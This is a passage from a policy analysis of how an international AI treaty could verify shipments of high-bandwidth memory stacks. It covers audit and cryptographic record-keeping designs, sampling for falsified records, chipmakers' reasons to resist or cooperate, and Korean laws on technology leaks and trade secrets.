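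The OPCW's Policy on Confidentiality (2017) classifies confidential information as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected. Its examples for the highest level include a detailed list of customers with the quantities sold to each, which is the kind of list an HBM treaty would depend on.

### Four audit designs

Suppose a memory maker produces and ships 1 million stacks in a quarter but declares only 950,000, and the other 50,000 go to a secret project in its own country. Whether anyone notices depends partly on how the treaty organizes its audits.

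| Design | Who sees customer names | What it can detect | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| National totals | The maker's own government | Differences between exports and imports | Misses sales within a country |
| Confidential treaty office | A few treaty staff | Differences between a seller's list and a buyer's | Leaks, or a seller and buyer who tell the same lie |
| Accounting firm | The firm's auditors | Also gaps between production, payments and shipments | Governments cannot check the firm's verdict |
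| Encrypted records | Nobody, until an auditor opens an entry | Later changes to records, and totals that disagree | A false entry stays false |

With national totals, each memory maker reports to its own government, which adds up the figures and sends the treaty body one number for each destination country. The treaty body compares these with what the importing countries report. It would not notice the missing 50,000 stacks because they never crossed a border.

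National totals can also reveal a company's shipments, because there are so few memory makers. If South Korea's total became public, SK Hynix could subtract its own shipments to work out Samsung's. The total for any country where Micron was the only maker would be Micron's own shipments.

A confidential treaty office would receive a list of deliveries from each memory maker and a list of receipts from each packaging plant, then match them. This would catch a maker that left out a delivery to a declared plant. It would still miss the 50,000 stacks, because a secret project would not send a list of receipts. The office would also need production figures to find them.

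### Secrecy rules from the chemical treaty

The chemical treaty has detailed rules for an office like this. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, the organization may request only the minimum data it needs, and staff may see confidential data only if their work requires it. A country gets at least 30 days' notice before an employee is cleared to see confidential information about activities there. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave.

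The government that provides a document decides how to classify it. OPCW (2008) tells governments not to send classified documents by email, post or courier. An accredited representative has to make an appointment and hand them over at headquarters in front of two staff members.

The most sensitive records may not have to leave the company. Under the 2017 policy, a customer list that inspectors need only during a visit can stay at the inspected site. An HBM auditor could likewise read Samsung's customer list at Samsung's office without taking a copy.

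If someone leaks information, the OPCW's Director-General must investigate. Current staff face disciplinary measures. Former staff can receive a written censure, a ban on future OPCW jobs or a loss of financial entitlements. In serious cases, the Director-General can waive an employee's legal immunity, which allows national courts to act. A special commission handles disputes between a member country and the OPCW. The OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff.

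An HBM treaty could copy most of this, with two changes. The annex requires the OPCW to share countries' annual declarations routinely with all members. If HBM declarations contained customer lists and were shared the same way, China would receive Samsung's list and South Korea would receive CXMT's. The treaty office should therefore circulate only totals and the results of its matching.

The penalties for leaking records also look too weak. An investor who knew Nvidia's HBM deliveries before the rest of the market could make far more money than an employee would lose in entitlements. The treaty should require member countries to make such leaks a crime, and it would need a way to compensate companies harmed by them.

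### An accounting firm that reports only the result

The treaty body could instead hire an accounting firm to visit the memory makers, packaging plants and main customers and compare their books. The firm would report only the total number of stacks and whether each company had passed. Its auditors could see production logs, so they would have a fair chance of noticing if a factory had made 1 million stacks but declared 950,000.

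*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) discusses giving private auditors a similar role in American export controls because the responsible agency has too few resources. The government would accredit the auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet.

The main weakness is that governments would have to trust the auditing firm's findings without checking them. A firm that earns large fees from Samsung or Nvidia might hesitate to fail them, and Beijing would be unlikely to trust an American firm. Two firms, one chosen by each side, could do the audit together and report only if they agreed on the result.

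The rules should also define "pass" precisely, including how large an error the firm may ignore. The treaty body would need the details after a failed audit, so the rules should specify in advance what the firm must reveal.

### Records that nobody can change unnoticed

Encryption could let companies submit detailed records that the treaty body cannot read. The basic tool is a commitment, which seals a record so that its owner can reveal it later but cannot change it in the meantime without being noticed.

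Suppose a memory maker delivers 10,000 stacks to a plant on March 3. It records the delivery, adds a long random number to the entry, and runs both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. It sends the treaty body only the code. Without the random number, the treaty body could find the quantity by trying every plausible one until it got the same code. If an auditor later asks about the delivery, the maker reveals the entry and the random number, and the auditor repeats the calculation to check that the codes match. If the maker had changed 10,000 to 9,000, they would not.

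Philippe, Glaser and Felten designed a system like this for North Korea's nuclear sites in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*. It combines the codes in pairs and repeats this with the results until one code represents the whole declaration. North Korea could hand over that code at the start of negotiations, then reveal one site at a time. If a declaration covered 4,000 HBM deliveries, a memory maker could let an auditor check one by revealing its entry and 12 codes, and the auditor would learn nothing about the others.

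Philippe and colleagues also gave each of 151,200 points on a map its own entry in the declaration, even if nothing was there. If the United States suspected a particular site, North Korea could open that entry to show whether it had declared the site, without revealing any others. A memory maker could do the same with serial numbers. An inspector who found a memory stack in an unexpected data center would send the stack's serial number to the maker, which would open only the entry for that number.

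*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a working prototype that tracks individual warheads. Each sealed update includes the code of the previous one, so changing an old record would break the chain. Each update also includes a zero-knowledge proof that it follows the treaty's rules, which doesn't reveal its contents. For HBM, such a proof could show that a delivery went to an approved packaging plant without naming the plant.

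In Perry's tests, preparing a proof took about 37 minutes on one rented server, and checking it took a fraction of a second. If HBM proofs were equally complex, one server could prepare proofs for 4,000 deliveries in about 100 days. Getting governments to agree on such a system would probably take longer. Vestergaard and colleagues warn that international organizations often struggle with slow decisions and cybersecurity concerns when adopting new technology.

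### Adding numbers without seeing them

Joint computation lets several parties calculate a total without showing each other their entries. Companies in Boston have used it for most of a decade to measure pay gaps, according to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts Track, and Work to Close, Wage Gaps*. Each company adds huge random numbers to its pay totals, then sends the masked totals to the university and the random numbers to an independent third party. The third party tells the university only the sum of the random numbers.

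The three memory makers could count their shipments in the same way. The figures below are invented and in thousands of stacks.

| | True shipments (kept secret) | Random number (sent to an accounting firm) | Masked figure (sent to the treaty office) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker A | 5,000 | 61,208 | 66,208 |
| Maker B | 3,300 | 18,455 | 21,755 |
| Maker C | 1,800 | 90,337 | 92,137 |
| Total | 10,100 | 170,000 | 180,100 |

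The firm tells the treaty office that the random numbers add up to 170,000. The office subtracts this from 180,100 and gets the correct total of 10,100, without seeing any maker's true figure. But if the office and the firm secretly shared their numbers, they could work out all three makers' figures.

This method protects companies better in Boston than it would in the HBM market. More than 200 employers joined the Boston project, and the system adds a little random noise to the results, according to Boston University's *How BU's Cryptographers Made Equity Unhackable*. With only three memory makers, any two could pool their figures and subtract them from the total to get the third's. Adding enough noise to prevent this would make the total too inaccurate to be useful.

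It would be better to calculate the difference between the number of stacks the makers declare and the number a packaging plant receives. The plant could join the calculation as a fourth party and enter its count as a negative number. If all the records agreed, the result would be zero and nobody would learn anything about volumes. A result of 50,000 would mean that the makers had declared 50,000 more stacks than the plant did, but auditors would not know which maker's records were involved.

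Neither commitments nor joint computation can prove that the original entry was true. A maker that shipped 1 million stacks could seal a declaration of 950,000 and use that number in every calculation, and the cryptographic checks would still pass. Philippe and colleagues rely on inspections to check what North Korea declares. Perry assumes that the American and Russian warhead databases are accurate, partly because an error could mean losing track of a weapon.

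Memory makers have a similar but weaker incentive to keep good records, because they need them to get paid. Sealing records early makes lying riskier, because a cheat must choose a false figure before knowing which entries auditors will open or what the buyer has declared.

### How many records to check

Computers can compare every serial number on two lists. Checking an invoice against a bank transfer or looking inside a box takes much longer, so auditors would do this only for a random sample. If a share *p* of the records is false and auditors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

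1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the chance that *n* random checks all land on true records is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When 1% of the records are false, 100 checks have a 63% chance of finding at least one, and 300 have a 95% chance. This assumes that auditors recognize a false record when they see it. The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

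A cheat could avoid detection by falsifying one large record instead of many small ones. Suppose the memory makers send 3,965 shipments of 10,000 stacks in a year and one of 350,000 stacks, which is enough for a cluster of about 100,000 H100-equivalents. The large shipment's record gives the right quantity but a false destination. Auditors who checked 300 of the 3,966 records at random would have less than an 8% chance of picking the false one.

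To fix this, auditors can pick individual stacks at random and check the shipment each one belongs to. The large shipment contains about 0.9% of all stacks, so 300 picks would have a 93% chance of finding it. The chance of finding false records then depends on how many stacks they cover, however the cheat divides those stacks among shipments. *Some Sample-Size Considerations in Material Accountancy Verification* (Sanborn, 1981) describes the same advantage in the IAEA's approach to nuclear material. Auditors could also check every very large shipment.

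Weighting the sample by quantity fails if the recorded quantities are false. If a maker recorded 350,000 stacks as 350, auditors would be much less likely to pick that record, and they could never pick a shipment the maker left out of its declaration. Auditors would therefore also have to choose stacks at a packaging plant, or batches in a factory's production log, and check whether the maker had declared them.

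Inspectors should assume that a cheat knows their methods. The IAEA considers many ways of diverting roughly enough material for a bomb, from a few large thefts to many small ones, and bases its calculations on the one it is least likely to detect. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to a uranium enrichment plant with invented but realistic numbers. The cheat's best strategy was to take about 80% of the material from enriched uranium and the rest from depleted uranium, which left inspectors with only an 11% chance of detecting the diversion. Someone diverting HBM could similarly hide some stacks among returns, some in scrap and some in small shipments, so auditors should calculate the chance of detection across all of these together.

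Random checks would be nearly useless at the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Auditors would have to check about 2.1 million of 40 million stacks to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of 56 falsely recorded ones.

### Comparing the paper with the goods

Most HBM goes to a small number of packaging plants, so a treaty body could probably visit all of them regularly. Auditors could arrive without notice, stop all movement in and out of the HBM store for a few hours, and scan the labels. They would look for a sample of the listed stacks to find any that had disappeared, and check a sample of the stacks on the shelves against the list to find any that nobody had declared. Labels are easy to copy, so auditors should also read some serial numbers electronically.

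Avellar considers on-site inspections of exported chips effective but expensive, and suggests using them mainly for high-risk exports. Video inspections cost less but are easier to fake, including with AI-generated video. For HBM, video might be good enough for routine counts between on-site inspections.

A plant that exaggerates its scrap could support the claim with scrap certificates, in which the plant or a recycler states that it has destroyed certain items. These certificates prove little by themselves, so auditors should also examine some of the failed packages the plant has kept.

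Checking even a few packages could be enough to expose a false yield. If a plant declared a packaging yield of 90% when the true figure was 96%, as in the earlier example, 60% of its reported failures would be false. If auditors asked to see five of these failures, chosen at random, there would be a 99% chance that at least one was missing or still worked.

Auditors can also check customers' books. When Nvidia buys HBM, its accounts should show the memory as raw material and later as part of finished chips. An auditor can compare those entries with the memory maker's deliveries and with the plant's stock.

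The 50,000 stacks that went to a secret project would not show up in any customer's books. Auditors would have the best chance of finding them at the memory maker's factory, where they could compare the production and test logs with the stock and the declared shipments. If the maker had falsified the logs too, some of its employees would still know. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective for checking many kinds of claims, including claims about chip production.

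## Why would the companies resist or cooperate?

The memory makers would probably refuse to name their customers if a government merely asked. Their contracts often require secrecy, and the companies worry that officials would use the data to interfere in the memory market. They would have much less reason to resist a legal duty that applied to all of them equally. Even then, the treaty body would have to keep each maker's figures from the other two, because rivals who can see each other's sales find it easier to fix prices.

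### The 2021 request for customer names

The closest real test came in 2021, when a worldwide chip shortage idled car factories in the United States. On September 24, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published *Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021), which had 13 questions for companies that make chips and 13 for companies that buy them. The bureau asked producers to identify the products with the largest order backlogs, name each product's top three customers and estimate the share of sales that went to each. It also asked for the past month's sales, the locations of factories and packaging plants, and how many days of stock the producers had.

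The deadline was November 8. A company could mark information as confidential, but it also had to submit a public version without that information.

Answering the U.S. survey was officially voluntary, but Park quotes a source at one company who expected Korean chipmakers to see it as obligatory (*Chipmakers balk at U.S. survey arguing information is secret*). The Biden administration had hinted that it might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private companies. The South Korean government openly expressed concern, according to KED Global's *S.Korea shows rare unease against US request for Samsung data* (2021).

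In the two weeks before the deadline, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo phoned the heads of all the major chip producers. On deadline day, she told Bloomberg that all of them had promised to send data, and repeated the threat to compel them if necessary.

The data arrived, but several large Asian chipmakers left out customer information. Samsung cited contractual obligations and said it had consulted the Commerce Department first. TSMC sent no customer-specific data. SK Hynix also left out customer information, according to The Asia Business Daily. The Nation's *Samsung, SK hynix withhold key data in US request* reports that both Korean companies also gave minimal sales and inventory details. Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli manufacturer, withheld its order backlog and recent sales because of non-disclosure agreements.

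### What Commerce learned without the names

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* says that more than 150 companies replied, including nearly every major producer. Buyers' median demand for the chips they highlighted was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019, and their median stock of the hardest-to-get chips had fallen from 40 days' supply to less than 5. The main bottleneck was a lack of factory capacity, and the worst shortages were in a few older types of chip, such as the microcontrollers used in cars and medical devices.

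The department was pleased with the quality of the replies, but it planned to contact companies that had not answered or had given less complete answers than their peers. It also said it would look into claims of unusually high prices.

A treaty body could not track HBM using the kind of medians and totals that were enough for Commerce to describe a shortage. Even complete answers to the 2021 questions would have left gaps. If a memory maker shipped 1 million stacks in a quarter and its top three customers took 85% of them, the other 150,000 stacks would have no customer names attached. That is enough for almost 19,000 accelerators with eight stacks each.

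### Would the companies defy a binding duty?

The 2021 episode is fairly strong evidence that a voluntary register would lack customer names, but much weaker evidence that the companies would defy a law.

One reason the companies might resist is that their contracts may forbid them to share customer records. Confidentiality clauses commonly make an exception for disclosures required by law. A binding duty to report might trigger such an exception, but a voluntary survey would not. The memory makers' contracts are secret, so outsiders cannot be sure what they allow. An exception might also cover orders from a national government but not requests from an international body, in which case each member country would need to write the duty into its own law.

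Commerce also had little reason to press the memory makers. KED Global's *US survey findings on chip shortage rattle global chipmakers* (2022) reports that Samsung and SK Hynix made very few of the older chips in shortest supply. Samsung had consulted the department before leaving out its customers, so it was probably not defying the department. An industry official told KED Global that chipmakers with American factories would have to answer if Washington insisted on sensitive information.

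In 2021, the United States asked American and foreign companies for data to help its own industries, and some people in South Korea feared that it was demanding trade secrets. A duty to share data might be easier to defend in South Korea if the country had agreed to it in a treaty. But the treaty body might include China, and Korean companies could find sharing data with that body more alarming than sharing it with the United States alone.

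### Which of the feared harms would remain?

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), whose members account for 98% of the US chip industry's revenue, gave the fullest statement of the industry's objections. It told the US Commerce Department that companies often have a contractual duty to protect their customers' identities, and that disclosing those identities or production levels could be "extremely damaging", but it did not say how.

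A Korean industry official told KED Global that disclosing yields could weaken chip manufacturers in price negotiations. Other experts expected customers to demand lower prices if they learned that a company had a lot of unsold stock. In a Reuters report summarized by Competition Policy International, a source feared that a leak would make it "really easy for a client to choose one chipmaker over another."

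HBM records would be sensitive for customers as well. If AMD could see Nvidia's deliveries, it could estimate how many accelerators Nvidia was about to sell. A sudden rise in deliveries of a new HBM version would also suggest a launch date.

Most of these harms would occur only if a buyer or competitor saw the data. The table shows what would happen if only a treaty body saw the data.

| Feared harm | Who would need the data | If only a treaty body had them |
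|---|---|---|
| Buyers demand lower prices because they know a maker's yield or stock | Buyers | Disappears unless someone leaks the data |
| A chip designer learns a rival's volumes or launch date | Rival designers | Disappears unless someone leaks the data |
| Memory makers learn who is winning which orders | Other memory makers | Remains if the treaty body publishes detailed totals |
| Customers lose trust in a maker that names them | Nobody, since the disclosure itself is enough | Remains, but matters less if every maker has to disclose |
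| Officials use the data to control prices or redirect supply | Governments | Remains, because governments run the treaty body |

The most important concern is that a government could use the records for other purposes. The Semiconductor Industry Association worried that the Commerce Department might use the answers to its 26 questions to allocate scarce chips, and complained that the department had not explained why it wanted the data. Commerce then announced that it would look into high prices, although none of the questions had asked about prices. A list showing who receives every HBM stack would be even more useful to an official who wanted to take memory from one company and give it to another.

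The treaty should therefore forbid any use of the declarations except counting chips. It would also help if memory makers sent customer names straight to the treaty office rather than through a national ministry, where officials could use them for other purposes despite the treaty.

The companies' concern about leaks is also reasonable, because a leak cannot be undone. The memory maker whose records leaked would suffer most of the harm, even though everyone would benefit from the treaty. Even if the treaty offered compensation, the company might struggle to prove that it lost a particular order because of the leak.

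On the other hand, the memory makers now ask their customers for similar information. In January 2026, all three began asking buyers to disclose their end customers and order volumes, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarized in TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026). They wanted to check that demand was real and that buyers were not stockpiling memory. The report does not single out HBM. If the makers also ask HBM buyers these questions, they may now know more about the final owners of accelerators than their ordinary sales records show.

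### Competition law and the DRAM cartel

Those questions to customers have since become evidence in an American lawsuit that accuses the three companies of conspiring to restrict the supply of DRAM.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrict trade. Companies may legally make similar decisions as long as each decides for itself. Sharing detailed sales data is legally risky because it can help a cartel survive. Each member can earn more by secretly selling above its agreed share, and the data can help the others catch it.

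Suppose the three memory makers secretly agreed to limit their combined HBM sales to 10 million stacks a quarter, and one of them sold Google an extra 500,000. The other two might notice that Google was buying less from them, but there could be many reasons for that. If they could read each other's treaty declarations, they would know within weeks who had broken the secret agreement.

Courts and regulators have good reason to be suspicious of this industry. In 2002, the US Justice Department opened a criminal investigation into a DRAM cartel. The State of Delaware's *Attorney General Carl C. Danberg Announces Lawsuit Against DRAM Manufacturers* (2006) reports that several companies and 12 individuals pleaded guilty and paid more than $730 million in fines. Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) were among the companies that pleaded guilty. Micron avoided criminal charges by cooperating with investigators.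 Consumers' lawyers settled a related lawsuit for $345 million in 2006, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron Accused of Fixing DRAM Prices*.

A later lawsuit accused the same three companies of restricting supply between 2016 and 2018. A court dismissed it in 2020, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2022.

The current case began on June 25, 2026, when 17 consumers and small businesses sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron in California. They allege that the companies cut production of conventional DRAM, moved capacity to HBM and failed to expand even though prices rose by 697% in 18 months. On November 14, Judge Noël Wise refused to dismiss the case, as LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit Against Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026) reports. The ruling means only that the allegations are plausible, and they remain unproven. The companies' formal answers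 are due on December 7.

Wise agreed with the companies that the move to HBM was not suspicious by itself, since HBM was more profitable. But all three allegedly asked customers almost identical questions starting in January 2026, and Wise found that this "strongly" supported an inference of conspiracy. The companies offered the AI boom as an innocent explanation, but Wise noted that the boom had begun years before the questions.

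The companies may have a better answer to this at trial. The shortage became acute only in late 2025, so each could have started worrying about hoarding at about the same time. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK Hynix, and Micron work to block memory hoarding* describes the three as individually investigating their customers.

Whoever wins, the case shows a difficulty for a treaty. The declarations would have to be uniform, or nobody could add them up. But if the three companies designed a common form for customer data among themselves, they would give future plaintiffs more evidence of the same kind. A government or treaty body should therefore write the form and require each company to submit it separately, because a company that follows a legal duty is not making an agreement with its rivals.

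Publishing industry totals could also raise antitrust concerns. Until 2023, American antitrust agencies had a guideline, written for health care but widely used elsewhere, that treated surveys of competitors as generally safe under four conditions. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, at least five companies had to take part, and no company could supply more than 25% of any figure. Three memory makers could not have met the last two conditions. The treaty body could publish just one worldwide figure a year, after a long delay.

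Memory makers may also fear that antitrust plaintiffs would demand their treaty declarations in court. The declarations would add little to the companies' legal risk, because plaintiffs can already ask a court to order the companies to produce the original sales records. The treaty could bar courts from using the declarations but leave the original records available, so that it wouldn't protect a cartel.

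### Full order books and one very large customer

The argument that disclosure would weaken the companies in price negotiations is less convincing in 2026 than in 2021. Even Apple, one of the world's largest memory buyers, had to accept steep increases. TrendForce cites a report that in the first quarter Samsung raised the price of iPhone memory by more than 80% and SK Hynix by around 100%. HBM for 2027 is already sold out or mostly under contract, so a customer that objected to the reporting would struggle to find another supplier.

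Memory makers' current bargaining power over buyers may not last. ARY News' *Samsung, SK Hynix warn of squeezed chip supplies for PCs, phones* reports that memory makers expanded aggressively after a boom in 2017, suffered for it and have been more cautious since. They are now investing heavily again. If demand for AI chips then fell, buyers would regain their bargaining power, but the companies would still have to report their records. They would probably judge a treaty by how it would affect them in a bad year.

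The memory makers also depend heavily on Nvidia, which used more than two-thirds of the world's HBM in 2025. Nvidia might object to a register that revealed its production in advance, and it could order less HBM for its next accelerator from a memory maker that upset it. Such orders can shift between suppliers quickly, as Samsung's gains with HBM4 showed.

Samsung and SK Hynix might also resist because China could retaliate against them. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi, and both sell a great deal of ordinary memory to Chinese companies. They know Beijing is willing to punish a memory maker, because in 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron's products. Naming Chinese customers could invite retaliation if China stayed outside the treaty. The risk would be much smaller if China joined, since Beijing would have agreed to the reporting.

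### The industry's warning to Washington

The memory makers' main concern in Washington in 2026 has been control of the market, not disclosure. In June, American business groups complained that the memory-chip shortage was raising electronics prices and threatening car and medical device production, according to Insurance Journal's *Automakers, Retailers Warn Memory-Chip Shortage Is Impacting Prices* (2026). Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio also asked the Commerce Department to act.

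SEMI, a trade association with more than 3,000 members, replied on July 1 in a letter to four cabinet secretaries. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron are all members (Deutscher, *Chipmakers urge White House to avoid broad memory market interventions*, 2026). In *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026), SEMI warns against "interventions that distort pricing or capacity decisions". It argues that investment and long-term contracts are already addressing the shortage, and asks for tax credits, faster permits and fewer regulations.

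In the letter, SEMI does not object to customer reporting, and it asks the government to help trace the minerals and chemicals that chipmakers buy. This suggests that the industry might accept a reporting duty if it trusted the government not to use the data to control prices or production.

An AI treaty would aim to limit computing power, and the MIRI draft would stop the production of AI chips wherever monitoring was not feasible. Companies that earn billions of dollars from HBM every quarter therefore have a reason to oppose such a treaty, even if it protected their data well. They could, for example, delay the reporting rules.

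Memory makers' interests might change once a strict treaty was in force. If inspectors could count a factory's output, its owner could argue for keeping it open. A memory maker might then prefer detailed reporting to a halt in production, and accurate records would help its case.

### What could change the companies' minds

Giving all three memory makers the same duties would probably do the most to get them to cooperate. If only Samsung had to name its customers, Nvidia could keep its name off the register by moving its orders to SK Hynix or Micron.

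The same reasoning applies to CXMT. Some American buyers may want to buy Chinese memory because of the shortage. Two members of Congress urged the Commerce Department not to authorize such purchases (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick*, 2026). CXMT has little HBM to sell so far, but if it had more and remained outside the treaty, a customer that wanted secrecy could buy from it.

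Memory makers would also need legal protection, so that a customer could not sue them for giving its name to the treaty body. The protection should cover only truthful disclosures through the official channel. Broader protection might let companies share the same data with each other and claim that the treaty allowed it.

Export licenses could provide a more positive incentive. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began requiring applicants for licenses to export advanced AI chips to certify that American customers come first. The House Select Committee on China praised the rule in its *Letter to the Department of Commerce on DRAM Shortages and Export Licensing* (2026) but warned that the HBM shortage could undermine it. The department could similarly offer faster approval or longer licenses to memory makers that passed their audits. This would matter most to Samsung and SK Hynix, which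 need American permission to bring new equipment into their Chinese factories.

Penalties would have to be much larger than those in the old cartel case. Bernstein's estimate implies that Samsung now earns $730 million in HBM revenue about every eight days. A fine set as a percentage of revenue would grow with the market, and losing export licenses would hurt even more.

A memory maker has little to gain commercially from a false declaration. At $15 per gigabyte and 36 GB per stack, 50,000 hidden stacks would bring in $27 million, or about 0.3% of Samsung's HBM revenue for a quarter. Even a small chance of losing its licenses would outweigh that. A company would be more likely to lie because its own government had asked it to, and that government would be unlikely to fine it afterwards. Only the other members of the treaty could then penalize the company, for instance by refusing to buy its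 memory or to sell it equipment.

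## What does Korean law let Samsung and SK Hynix hand over?

Korean law probably lets Samsung and SK Hynix tell a treaty body who bought their HBM and how many stacks they delivered, as long as their customers agree. But it tightly restricts sharing technical data about how they make HBM. No Korean law requires either company to send customer records to an international body, and officials who already hold some of these records could not freely pass them on. South Korea's National Assembly would have to approve the treaty and would almost certainly need to pass a separate law to carry it out.

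### Is HBM a protected technology?

South Korea has two main laws against technology leaks. The older is the Industrial Technology Act, which CSET, a US research center, translated as the *Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology* (2023). The act covers "methods and technological information necessary for the development, production, dissemination, and use of products" that the government has listed or certified. The most sensitive of these are national core technologies, which "may have a significant adverse effect on national security" and the economy if they leak abroad.

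The trade ministry's published list of core technologies does not name HBM, but Samsung's *Semiconductor Technology Security*, updated in June 2026, includes two entries that describe it. One covers the design, processing and 3D stacking of DRAM of the 30-nanometer class or lower (a smaller number means finer circuits). The other covers the 3D assembly and testing of DRAM. Since HBM is stacked DRAM and current versions are well below 30 nanometers, its design and manufacturing process almost certainly count as core technology.

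The newer law, the Strategic Industries Act, took effect in August 2022. It protects technology that, in the law firm Shin & Kim's summary, has "a significant impact on national and economic security". Its chip list has similar DRAM entries with a limit of 16 nanometers, which current HBM also meets.

| | Industrial Technology Act (core technology) | Strategic Industries Act (strategic technology) |
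|---|---|---|
| DRAM covered | 30-nanometer class or lower | 16-nanometer class or lower |
| Sending technology abroad | Approval if the state helped fund the research, otherwise a report in advance | Approval in every case |
| Ignoring an order to stop | Up to 10 million won a day | No daily penalty |

The companies would therefore need approval for current HBM, regardless of who paid for the research. Approval under the Strategic Industries Act also satisfies the corresponding requirement in the older law.

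"Export" has a broad meaning in these rules. According to Shin & Kim, it includes giving technical material to foreign governments for certification, submitting it to a foreign court and letting a foreign company view it in cloud storage. Treaty bodies are not among the examples, but the list ends with a catch-all for any other method. Samsung should therefore assume it would need approval to show HBM process data to a foreign treaty inspector, even if the inspector took no copy.

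Under the 2023 text of the Industrial Technology Act, anyone who steals or improperly discloses core technology for use abroad faces at least three years in prison. The National Assembly raised the penalties in December 2024, effective July 2025, according to Shin & Kim. The maximum fine for such leaks rose from 1.5 billion won to 6.5 billion won, or about $4.8 million. Data Center Dynamics' *South Korea trebles maximum prison sentence for tech IP theft* adds that sentencing guidelines from 2024 allow up to 18 years in prison. By Bernstein's estimate, Samsung earns $4.8 million from HBM in a little over an hour, so prison probably worries its managers more than the fine.

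A separate espionage law has also become stricter. Until September 2026, it mainly covered spying for North Korea. AsiaOne's *South Korea's expanded espionage law takes effect* (2026) reports that it now covers all foreign countries, partly to protect chip technology. The law applies to state secrets, which would not normally include a private company's customer list. Employees might still hesitate to hand records to foreign officials, so a law carrying out the treaty should state that official declarations are not espionage.

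### Are shipment records technology?

Neither law mentions shipment records. The following table applies their definitions to the data an HBM treaty might request.

| Data | Protected technology? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Customer names | No | Commercial information |
| Number of stacks delivered | No | A quantity of goods, although it can help outsiders estimate yield |
| Delivery sites and dates | No | They describe where goods went |
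| Serial numbers | Probably not | Unless the number encodes process details |
| Yield at the memory factory | Arguable | It measures how well a process works but does not explain the process |
| Test logs | Arguable | More likely if they include test conditions or types of defect |
| Process settings and stacking methods | Yes | They match the listed DRAM technologies |

The strongest argument for leaving out the first three is that the Industrial Technology Act covers only technical information. In May 2026, the Supreme Court applied an older version of the act to a case about ultrapure water systems for chip factories. It described industrial technology as methods or technical information that fell within the scope the government had officially announced. A list showing that SK Hynix delivered 10,000 stacks to a plant in Taiwan doesn't fit that description.

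However, the trade ministry has sometimes taken a broad view of what counts as national core technology. In 2018, campaigners and the families of sick workers wanted to see Samsung's reports on chemicals in its factories. A ministry committee found that the reports contained national core technology, partly because a competitor could infer it from process names, factory layouts and monthly chemical use. The following year, the National Assembly barred public agencies from disclosing information on core technology unless disclosure was unlikely to harm national security or the economy. Any such disclosure now needs the minister's consent and a committee review.

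Someone could make a similar argument about stack counts, because they can reveal a company's yield. Suppose a memory maker declares 1 million stacks of 12 layers, and an outsider knows that it processed 40,000 wafers with 500 DRAM dies each. The stacks contain 12 million working dies out of 20 million, so the overall yield is 60%. This argument is weaker than the one about the chemical reports, because yield shows how well the process works but nothing about how to copy it, and analysts already make similar calculations. Still, a cautious official could use the 2018 decision to delay a declaration.

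The companies could settle much of this before any treaty existed. A company can ask the ministry to decide whether a technology it holds is on the core list. Since 2025, the ministry has also been able to tell companies to apply for such a decision. Samsung or SK Hynix could submit a blank declaration form and ask whether completing it would disclose core technology. If the ministry decided that customer names, stack counts and delivery sites were not covered by the law, the companies could declare them without seeking approval each time.

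Factory audits would be more difficult because they would reveal a memory maker's yield. To check whether the maker has hidden working stacks, auditors need to see the final test results, including the failures. If the log shows that 1.25 million stacks were tested and 1 million passed, the yield at this step was 80%. If the maker could withhold the failures, it could label good stacks as defective and send them to a secret project. A reasonable compromise would be to let auditors see, at the factory, each stack's serial number and whether it passed, but not the test conditions or reasons for failure. The government should approve this access once, to cover all audits, because a committee review before each visit would give the company plenty of warning.

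Whistleblowers also need protection. The Industrial Technology Act bars employees of companies that hold industrial technology from divulging "any secret" they learn at work, and the 2023 text sets a penalty of up to five years in prison. This wording could cover a customer list, even though the list is not technology. South Korea's whistleblower protection law is designed for reports to domestic recipients about breaches of particular Korean laws. An employee who told a treaty body about undeclared HBM might therefore be taking a serious legal risk.

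### When a customer list is a trade secret

A customer list can be a trade secret even if it contains no protected technology, because the Unfair Competition Prevention and Trade Secret Protection Act covers business as well as technical information. Information qualifies if the public doesn't know it, it has independent economic value, and its owner manages it as a secret.

Most HBM delivery records would meet all three. The number of stacks Nvidia received from SK Hynix last month is secret, even though it is publicly known that Nvidia buys from the company. Samsung signs a non-disclosure agreement with each corporate customer, lets only authorized employees see the customer's information, and filters outgoing emails that mention corporate customers. These precautions would help it show in court that it manages the records as a secret.

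Trade-secret law would not stop Samsung from disclosing its own secrets, but some of the information in its files belongs to its customers. For example, a forecast from AMD could reveal AMD's production plans. Samsung could break the law if it breached a duty of confidentiality by disclosing the forecast to gain an improper benefit or harm AMD. A company completing a compulsory declaration would have neither aim. South Korea's Criminal Act also excuses acts that a law requires or authorizes, which should protect the employees who prepared the declaration.

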